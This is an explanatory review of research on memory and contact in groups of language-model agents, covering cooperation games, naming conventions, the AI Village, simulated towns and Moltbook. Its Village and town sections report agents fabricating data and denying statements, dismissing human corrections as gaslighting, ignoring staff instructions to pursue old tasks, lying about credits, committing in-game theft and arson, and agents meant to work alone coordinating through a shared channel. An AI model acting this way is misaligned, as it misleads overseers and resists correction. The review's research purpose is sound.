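In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied the length of agents' memories in a game called the Social Particle Swarm. They scattered 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, across a square map 500 units wide. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect, and played against every other agent within 50 units.

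The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, and two defectors lose 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 2. Distance shrinks the payoff, so agent $i$'s score for one step is

$$G_i=\sum_{j}\frac{g(s_i,s_j)}{1+d_{ij}}$$

where $g(s_i,s_j)$ is the payoff for the two players' choices, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and the sum covers all of $i$'s neighbours. Against any one neighbour, defecting pays more in that step, whatever the neighbour does. But a cluster of cooperators does far better than a cluster of defectors, and an agent surrounded by defectors would do better alone, with a score of zero. The prompt told the agents to maximise their total payoff and suggested no tactics.

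An agent with a memory length of 2, for example, saw its last two encounters with each neighbour, including both agents' choices and its own payoff. The software kept this record even if the neighbour moved away and came back, so agents had continuity without writing their own records. Agents with a memory length of 0 still saw what each neighbour was currently doing.

In the main experiment, each agent also had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. In a second version, the researchers left the personality section out of the prompt.

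| Encounters remembered per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities (%) | Cooperation without personalities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 50.9 |

*Average over ten runs with personalities and three without.*

When agents had personalities, remembering a single encounter removed most of the cooperation. Clusters of cooperators kept forming and collapsing, and the average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 3.8. When they remembered three encounters, the agents scattered across the map and nearly all defected. The groups without memory played the same game, so the collapse of cooperation meets this report's definition of an emergent pattern.

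Without personalities, the agents stayed broadly cooperative, although cooperation still fell by almost half. Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defect early and that the others remember it. Agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55 when agents remembered one encounter), but a personality score may also lead the model to act out a character. In the paper's illustrative example, an agent explains that its high neuroticism makes it anxious about being exploited. If 100 agents with identical, average scores also stopped cooperating, differences in personality could not be the cause.

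Hishiki and colleagues examined why agents with more memory cooperated less. Each agent gave a short reason for its choice, and the researchers used a language classifier to rate the sentences that referred to the past from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average rating fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with three remembered encounters. Agents without memory wrote mostly about building trust, while those with longer memories increasingly cited past defections. The researchers conclude that the model interprets its history more negatively as the history grows.

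The agents might simply have been describing a worse situation. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled, and the average still fell, from +0.49 to −0.09. This weakens that explanation, but groups with longer memories may already have contained more defectors by then. A cleaner test would vary the length of the history shown to one agent while keeping the share of defections the same. The experiment also didn't include a neutral record of equal length, so the length of the prompt could have affected the result.

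In some earlier simulations with simple programmed players, memory supports cooperation because players can reward it, while in others memory traps players in retaliation. Gemini's behaviour resembles the second pattern, but other language models might retaliate less. The first version of the paper included results for a second model, Gemma 3 4B, which the researchers have since removed until they can validate them.

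### How a group settles on a name

Memory gives agents reasons to distrust one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help them agree in a coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the *naming game*, an existing game for studying how people arrive at shared words.

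The standard version had 24 agents and ten letters of the alphabet to use as names. In each encounter, the software picked two agents at random and showed each of them the letters in a random order, along with a record of both choices and the result from each of its last five encounters. Each agent then chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The agents did not know who their partner was or that they belonged to a group.

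At first the agents rarely chose matching letters. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent was using it. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, while those running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Memory is necessary here almost by definition, because unbiased agents that started each encounter with an empty record would match about one time in ten, however long they played. The winning letters are more informative. Different runs of the same model ended on different letters, so the outcome was path dependent, but some letters won much more often than others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B, this happened even though agents with empty memories showed no clear preference among the ten letters.

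To find the source of this *collective bias*, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and followed Llama 3.1 70B through its first three encounters:

1. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.
2. In the second encounter, it almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Averaged over the four equally likely histories, it chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, so there was still no clear bias.
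3. In the third encounter, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

Part of the difference came from agents that had failed twice. The model returned to M 85 per cent of the time after failing with M and then Q, but returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time after failing with Q and then M. A small advantage for M then grew, because agents that met more partners using M recorded more successes with M.

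A single agent with an empty memory therefore showed no bias, but the model already had a biased response to certain histories. Anyone could find this bias in a single session by pasting those histories into the prompt. The group produced the histories and amplified the model's response to them. Testing a model only in a fresh session can therefore miss a bias that pushes a group towards one option.

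### How a minority changes the name

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it usually kept it indefinitely. To see what could make a group switch, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. With fewer, the group stayed mixed, because the added agents never changed their letter.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 2 per cent in one case, a single agent in a group of 48, and 67 per cent, a majority, in another. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Letters that tended to win from a fresh start were also harder to overturn. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their weaker letter even without any committed agents.

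The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 70B, the model with the 2 per cent threshold, played in a larger group and remembered three encounters instead of five. Still, they suggest that a convention's stability depends on both the model and the convention, and that a large majority in favour does not by itself make a convention secure.

### Does the size of the group matter?

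Running thousands of agents through a language model is expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided most of the cost by measuring the model first. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only

$$\frac{4^{6}-1}{3}=1365$$

different histories, counting the empty one. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every one of these histories. They then simulated groups using the stored probabilities, and the results agreed closely with games in which the models made every choice.

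The experiments tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings, running each pair 1,000 times in groups of 24. Interaction strengthened some preferences that single agents already had, reversed others, and created new ones where single agents had been neutral. A single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents' preferences between "her" and "his" were nearly the same across the four models, but Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". The words served only as labels in the game, so these results don't measure attitudes towards the people the words describe.

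Size determined how much luck mattered. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of different sizes settled on "African" in the following share of runs:

| Agents in the group | Runs ending on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 72.0 |
| 100 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome. In a large one, these accidents largely cancel out, and the model's responses to its histories decide the result. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

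$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_i\sum_j x_i\,x_j\,P_k(i,j)$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose current history is $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with history $i$ moves to history $k$ after meeting an agent with history $j$. The first term counts agents leaving history $k$ and the second counts those arriving. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting shares and the model's probabilities determine the outcome. It also accounts for some groups that never agreed, including large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", where agreement on either word was unstable and so both stayed in use.

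The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a result from a group of ten may not hold for a group of a thousand. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and groups with a mix of models might behave differently.

### Agreement without memory

Agents can also agree on an arbitrary choice without remembering anything, if they can see what everyone else is doing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studied groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions. The software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it all the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the agents had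 no memory of earlier rounds and their prompts did not ask them to follow the majority.

Most models followed it anyway. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

where $\beta$, the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so $m=0.2$. With $\beta=1$, an agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which merely preserves the split. With $\beta=3.5$, it does so about 80 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. Below 1, the majority tends to fade.

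Complete agreement requires $\beta$ to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. This threshold rises as the group grows, while for most models $\beta$ fell, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. There is less evidence on how long large groups take to agree, with only one GPT-4 Turbo run with 1,000 agents.

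Larger groups thus became less able to agree in this experiment, but more predictable in the naming game. This is probably because De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a list that grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game reads at most five encounters, whatever the group's size.

The list also served as a partial memory for the group. No agent remembered its past, but the list contained every earlier choice that was still in effect. In a real system, a shared document or message board could play the same role.

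Choosing the same opinion is far simpler than working together, and De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to handle complex joint tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more extensive cooperation in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone found a shared channel, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work among themselves.

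### Can contact make identical agents different?

The games above test whether agents become more alike. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early experiment on whether contact could give them separate personalities. Ten agents started on a 50-by-50 grid, all running Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They began with no personality or memories and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation, and moved or stayed put.

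The grid was empty, but the agents began to mention caves, hills, treasure and trees, and these inventions spread among agents that were close enough to talk. Hashtags also spread. Agent 0 introduced "#cooperation" in the first step, its neighbour Agent 1 started using it, and Agent 8 did the same after joining them. Given this order, the agents probably copied each other, although agents that share a model could also invent the same words independently.

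Takata and colleagues gave each of the ten agents a 93-question personality test before and after the run. At the start, nine agents had the same personality type and one had another. By the end, the group had five types. They conclude that individuality emerged through interaction.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for spreading words. The test assigns types by which side of the midpoint scores fall on, and most of the agents' initial scores were close to the midpoint, so a few changed answers could produce a new type. The agents also rewrote their summaries 100 times, with some randomness each time, and might have become different from one another without ever meeting. Agent 9 had neighbours only at the first step, yet it developed a vocabulary of its own and often mentioned a "cave system". Running ten agents permanently out of range of one another would show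 how different they can become through their summaries alone.

Contact may even have made the agents more similar in what they discussed. Their messages to each other clustered around a few topics, although their private summaries still differed widely.

### Two copies of Claude in one conversation

Contact can strongly affect agents within a single session, even without lasting memory. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing published with it in May 2025, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no task. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. The word "consciousness"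 appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analysed, an average of 96 times in each.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, using "attractor" in the same sense as the studies of Telephone chains, and said that nobody had intentionally trained the model to behave this way. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began, so the full pattern depended on a set-up that kept them talking.

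Later models behaved differently in much the same set-up. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The spiritual ending appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent of its conversations by exchanging single emojis. Mythos Preview most often talked about its uncertainty over its own experience, and 55 per cent of its conversations ended with the two copies coherently but repetitively discussing why they couldn't stop.

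So contact between two copies doesn't always lead to the same outcome. The exchange seems to amplify each model's own tendencies, much as the naming game amplified small differences in how models responded to their histories. Some of the themes can appear without a second model, since Claude Opus 4.1 also wrote about its own nature in Szeider's experiment.

It is less clear whether the escalation needs a second model. The Anthropic card for Mythos Preview also describes tests in which a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". Mythos Preview invented stories with recurring characters, made them more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually shortened its replies to an emoji or two. Its own earlier replies were enough to keep the escalation going. In a more informal version of the test, Claude Opus 4 just answered each "hi" with a fun fact about the number of greetings so far. Opus 4's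 spiritual conversations may therefore have depended on a partner that replied in a similar way, though a single anecdote is weak evidence for that.

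## What has been seen in small groups that run for weeks or months?

In the laboratory games, researchers decided what the agents could remember and whom they met. Groups that run for weeks in a more open setting encounter a far wider range of events, but it is harder to tell what caused their behaviour. The longest-running group is the AI Village, where several of the earlier examples of distorted notes came from.

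The non-profit AI Digest started the Village in April 2025 with four agents, which ran for two hours each weekday. By mid-2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day, as Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer, email account and memory file, and the agents talk in a shared chat. The staff set a new goal every week or so, such as selling merchandise or reducing poverty, and sometimes let the agents choose their own. Each agent keeps its memory file from one goal to the next.

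People have influenced the group throughout. In the first months any viewer could write in the chat, and with that help the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. After the staff closed the chat to viewers, the agents made $200 from merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, though it had no control condition. Binksmith estimates in *How the AI Village works* that the staff now send up to four steering messages a week, besides the one that sets the goal. The staff also decide which agents share a chat room, usually putting the most capable model from each leading developer in one room and the rest in another.

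### Beliefs that spread through the chat

The Village's best-known group error began while the agents were planning an event in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and the other agents went along with it until every agent believed the list was real. According to the AI Village staff's review of 2025, each agent lost more than eight hours to the error, or about four days at the Village's pace at the time.

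The other agents heard of the list from o3, so the error spread through contact. It also depended on some form of memory, since a belief can last four days only if it stays in the agents' notes or keeps reappearing in the chat. No agent had to lie, because o3 tended to forget that its placeholder data was invented. The staff searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found only 64 cases in which an agent stated that it intended to fabricate something and then did it.

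Nobody has tested how much the group added. A fresh model that hears about a contact list from a colleague would probably start looking for it too. But agreement among several agents may make a false belief harder to drop.

Kozobarich describes a case that fits this idea, in which the agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting, because their logs showed that they had discussed the document and looked for it. The logs were accurate, but they did not show that the document existed. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Agents that read this history could wrongly learn to dismiss accurate corrections.

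A group can also lose confidence in a correct record. While the agents were building a computer game together, each one secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it had rolled a one, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

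In the same game, the agents voted out a colleague after a technical fault. A staff member explained the next day that the fault was real, but the agents let their vote stand. One agent recorded in its memory that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues", a note that could affect how it treated that colleague long after the game. The rules gave the agents a reason to distrust one another, so the game is not a good indication of how often this happens in ordinary work.

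Doubt has spread outside the game too. The AI Village staff report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims that its interface was broken led other agents to doubt their own working computers. Contact has also helped to correct a belief. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), when the other agents talked Gemini out of its belief in a hostile adversary, Gemini also ran basic network diagnostics that contradicted it.

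Some group effects happen too quickly for stored memory to matter. When the staff gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents praised and added to each other's ideas, and within five minutes the plan had become a worldwide project with time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. As in the conversations between two copies of Claude, the current chat was probably enough to cause the escalation.

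### Old habits under new goals

An agent's memory outlasts each goal, so the agent can keep working on something after the staff have told it to stop. In August 2025 the staff asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how o3 instead spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. When the staff told it on the first day to follow the goal, o3 played one session of the number puzzle 2048, said it would continue, and went straight back to its spreadsheets.

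o3's notes offer one explanation. It had added the new goal to its memory without removing the old tasks about the spreadsheet, so it still treated them as current. But o3 had also neglected the earlier merchandise contest, in that case to give other agents technical support. GPT-5, with a memory of its own, spent a day and a half of the games week on a different spreadsheet. The two OpenAI models may therefore share a tendency to drift into such work, while o3's notes determined which spreadsheet it looked for. Deleting the old tasks from a copy of its memory would have tested this.

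In a later case, an agent's behaviour changed when it lost a note. The staff firmly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume that failures were its own mistakes, and its performance improved while this instruction was at the top of its memory. After repeated rewriting removed the instruction, Gemini went back to seeing bugs everywhere. This is only an informal before-and-after comparison of one agent, but the behaviour changed in the expected direction both times.

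Newer models seem less prone to these habits. By the end of 2025, the staff had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon its goals as o3 did. No agent won a game in the August 2025 contest, but Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games in four days in June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026). But in those four days, DeepSeek wrote a library of gameplay "protocols" and needed six automatic reminders to play anything.

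The staff also change how they run the Village. In May 2026, for example, the opening message of AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) reminded the agents that they could update their memories about the goal they had just finished. AI Digest therefore provides a dated list of harness changes with its *AI Village dataset*, which includes about 165,000 memory entries, and advises researchers to read the list before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

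### Notes for later selves

Village agents write a lot for their own future sessions and for newcomers. Kozobarich mentions essays, handoff notes, lessons learned and poems, which the agents keep in online documents and code repositories. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that the next day it would believe its own memory and "act as though the compression is lossless". A fresh model given the same prompt might write something similar, which is also true of the agents' essays on identity.

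Most of these notes seem to have little effect, because the agents rarely return to them. They write guides for new agents but don't point new agents to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down, even though they can search the Village's history. The memory file is different because the harness puts it in every prompt. Kozobarich cites a similar result from TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents' writings helped preserve information only when later agents read and reused them.

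### The same contest without a shared chat

The Village's best evidence about social contact comes from repeats of the games contest in which agents could not share information through the group chat. According to the AI Village staff, these agents stayed with the first game they found. When agents could use the chat, they announced which games were going well, others copied them, and the copiers scored more than they would have alone. In the August contest, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried four games before following Claude Opus 4 to the game 2048, where its best score was slightly higher than Opus 4's.

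The agents without a chat couldn't copy each other, and they also didn't change games on their own. An early accident determined which game each of them played for the rest of the contest, though news from other agents could prompt a switch.

The contrast has exceptions. Even with the chat, GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute and never switched, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games, mostly because it kept deciding they were broken. The staff's review doesn't give the number of repeats or the scores.

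The staff also gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent. In these few experiments, one agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. Help and interference from colleagues may cancel out, as the 93 contacts suggest, or the agents may mostly work in parallel. It seems a group can develop shared beliefs and disputes without getting more done than one of its members.

With only one copy of each model, researchers can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from its history. The staff acknowledge this limit. They later added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Binksmith reports that the staff noticed no major difference in competence over four months. But they weren't judging whether the two agents had formed the same habits, and the agents differed in their harness as well as their history.

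### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents running on different models. The researchers set up five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations, put ten agents in each, and planned to run them for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four, with two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The researchers chose these models partly for their low cost, so the results may not apply to each company's strongest model.

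Each agent had three kinds of memory. The software kept a log of events, actions and conversations that the agent could search. The agent also wrote summaries in a diary and kept a record of its relationship with each other agent, including a label such as "collaborator" or "rival" and a level of trust.

The agents needed energy to stay alive and had to buy it with credits. Every few days they presented their achievements and voted on who deserved more credits. They could also propose laws, which needed 70 per cent support to pass.

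The outcomes differed greatly. The survival and voting data in the table below come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a summary by Emergence AI, the company that built the towns. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
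| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, with some dissent |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes, with strong disagreement |

The crime totals are uncertain. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to only 237. News reports can also be misleading. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, called Claude's town the only one to maintain "order and its entire population", but Gemini's town also kept all ten agents.

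The Grok agents died within four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't do what was needed to survive, which may reflect trouble with the harness more than a social collapse.

### What one run per town can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the numbers varied but each town's broad outcome stayed the same. But they give detailed results for only one run of each set-up and don't state how many others there were. They make no statistical claims about which model is better.

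The ten agents in a town are not ten independent trials, because each responds to what the others do. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back at once. Within 90 minutes, a third agent, Flora, had stolen credits from Anchor. A different first exchange might have led to a calmer town.

Suppose that every single-model town had the same 50 per cent chance of dying out, whatever its model. Exactly two of the four would then die out 37.5 per cent of the time, so the survival figures from one run each are weak evidence that the models differ. Now suppose that each town ran three times and always ended the same way. Under equal chances, the three runs of one model would agree with a probability of 1/4, and all four models would show such agreement with a probability of

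$$\left(\frac14\right)^4=\frac1{256}$$

The repeats could therefore be much stronger evidence than the run that Akkil and colleagues describe in detail. The gap between 0 and 683 crimes is also hard to explain by luck, although retaliation can make a small early difference grow.

Every town had all three memory systems, so the study can't show what memory contributed. It does give some evidence about how a model's behaviour is affected by the other agents around it, because the same models appeared in both single-model and mixed towns.

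Emergence AI states that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, but according to the paper, the two Claude agents there committed only three violations in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three against Flora, an agent that ran on Gemini in this town. On day 10, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

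In the Claude-only town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At its mixed-town rate of 3 in 4,122, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of committing none in that many actions, or a higher chance if violations come in clusters. The other nine agents in the Claude-only town had clean records too, which makes it more likely that the agents' company affected their behaviour. But retaliating against an arsonist isn't the same as adopting the arsonist's norms. Giving a fresh Claude agent the same provocation would show whether ten days in the mixed town had changed Kade's behaviour.

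Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations fell from 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. However, the roles Grok played also changed. Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents in the Grok town's first fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. It would be fairer to compare only the three roles that Grok played in both towns.

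The researchers also suggest that internal restraint may explain why crime in the mixed town levelled off. The company's summary links the levelling-off to the deaths of seven of the ten agents, which is a simpler explanation.

### How the available tools shaped the crimes

Akkil and colleagues gave the agents a tool for burning down buildings, as well as tools for punching and stealing, which they included to create moral dilemmas. In the tools' descriptions, they stated that these acts were criminal. But they also told an agent to use the arson tool only if its character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which could be read as a cue for role-play.

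Other instructions gave the agents reasons to misbehave. The standard prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", though it also warned that violence was criminal. Agents started with three credits and needed credits to live, and a theft could bring in up to ten. Anchor was called a "conflict mediator", but its role description told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations.

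All the towns used the same tools and instructions, so these can't explain why one town had more crime than another, but they do affect how much crime there was overall. The number of arsons measures how a model responds when it has an arson tool in a fictional town, and without that tool there would have been no arsons in any town. The instructions also make it doubtful that the violence was emergent. Running the towns again with neutral roles and plainer tool descriptions would show how much of the violence came from the wording.

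The agents had no dedicated tool for lying, so their lies may reveal more about the models. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims to have run out of credits against the account records and confirmed 18 false claims in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies of this kind, although a lie sent to five agents counted five times.

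The more admirable behaviour also had some basis in the instructions. Lovely, a Claude agent in the mixed town, published a statistical analysis with four predictions to check later, cited earlier papers by other agents, and built a monument to agents that had died. Lovely's role description called it the city's "memory and conscience", and the standard prompt described scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town.

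### Personal agents at a Californian gathering

In June 2026, the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in northern California, offered participants personal AI agents that ran on Hermes, each with its own memory. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents and 4,866 messages from participants, or about 20 per agent.

The agents recommended events, answered practical questions and negotiated introductions with one another. The system suggested 572 of 9,688 possible connections to people, and in 147 cases the people began chatting. On a forum that one participant built, agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. In another project, software personas allocated $10,000 of community money on residents' behalf, but the residents did not confirm the final decisions.

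The agents had lasting memories, but 82 per cent of the 11,593 negotiations over introductions ended within two exchanges. The trial therefore provides little evidence about long relationships between agents.

Some of the problems did not depend on memory or a relationship. One agent invented details about its owner within a few messages of being set up. The agents also used up a shared supply of credits, which can happen whenever many users draw on one budget, even if they never interact.

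Before the gathering, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would form local norms within a week and begin to bargain. It also predicted that people with active agents would make more new connections than people with dormant ones. Testing this would have allowed a comparison between the two groups, although people who kept their agents active might have been more sociable anyway. Cosmos Institute reports no results for these predictions. It describes the trial as an initial field test and leaves a comparison of human-led and agent-led activities for the next trial.

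### Which observations had a comparison?

The AI Village staff describe the events in their project as *existence proofs*, meaning that they show what can happen but not how often or why. Most observations from the other two projects are also existence proofs. The rest involved some comparison, but none compared agents with memory to agents without it.

| Observation | What it was compared with |
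|---|---|
| Village agents copied each other's games | The same goal without a shared chat; number of repeats not given |
| The Village achieved about as much as one agent | Single agents with the same goals, in a few experiments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a note to assume its own error | The same agent after it lost the note |
| Towns on different models had different outcomes | One another, with one detailed run each |
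| A Claude agent stole in the mixed town | The Claude-only town, with one detailed run each |
| Every Village agent believed in o3's contact list | Nothing |
| Doubts about working computers spread | Nothing |
| o3 spent a games contest looking for a spreadsheet | Nothing |
| Village agents took a correction for gaslighting | Nothing |
| Agents in California worked on a constitution | Nothing |

Researchers could still make some of the missing comparisons using the AI Digest dataset, which includes the Village's chat and the agents' memories. They could reconstruct roughly what an agent had in its prompt just before it accepted a false claim, then run the model many times with and without the other agents' messages. The public files don't include the exact prompts, but AI Digest may release those separately to vetted researchers.

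## Did a society form among the agents on Moltbook?

Moltbook brought far more agents into contact than the AI Village or the simulated towns. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw. Agents write posts, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. Officially, humans can only read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Widely shared screenshots soon showed agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and proposing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, described the site as "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

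The agents on Moltbook could keep files between sessions, and they met in large numbers. Within days they seemed to have a religion and forms of government that nobody had designed. Moltbook therefore looked like a far larger version of Smallville, and it seemed to strongly support the idea that memory and contact produce new social behaviour.

However, some of this came from the agents' instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes the file that an agent receives when it joins. The file includes an instruction to check Moltbook every 30 minutes, with the explanation that "communities need participation to thrive". Ning Li adds that the instructions suggested topics, including life as an AI agent.

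Crustafarianism also drew on material that the agents had in common. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and its standard persona file describes an agent that wakes up fresh and persists through its files. According to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the religion holds that consciousness is a kind of moulting and that memory survives through backups of the persona file. Agents that shared this file could write about these themes without influencing one another.

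### Three measurements

Three large studies of Moltbook's public data reached different conclusions about how social the agents were. They are *Agents in the Wild*, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 agents, 9 days | Keywords, and who replied to whom | Much talk of governance, trade and religion, but few mutual exchanges |
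| Li and colleagues | 38,830 agents that posted, 12 days | Changes in an agent's posts after comments and votes; who received attention each day | Hardly any influence, no lasting leaders |
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents, about a month | Posting before and after an agent's most successful post; recurring kinds of post | More posting after success, shared conventions |

Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments for words associated with ten social phenomena. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion, and concluded that the agents had developed social institutions within three to five days. But keyword counts can't distinguish an institution from talk about one. They don't show whether a proposed vote was held or whether agents obeyed a rule. The religion Crustafarianism had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, fewer than one in 500 of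 the agents in the sample.

The replies suggest much weaker social ties. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Most comments (88.8 per cent) responded to a post rather than to another comment, and 47.3 per cent of submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. Mutual exchanges were even rarer in the other samples, at 2.9 per cent in *MoltNet* and 1.09 per cent in Ning Li's data. Li gives 20 to 30 per cent as typical of human social networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit, which is a closer comparison, and also finds fewer mutual exchanges on Moltbook and smaller differences in what its communities discuss.

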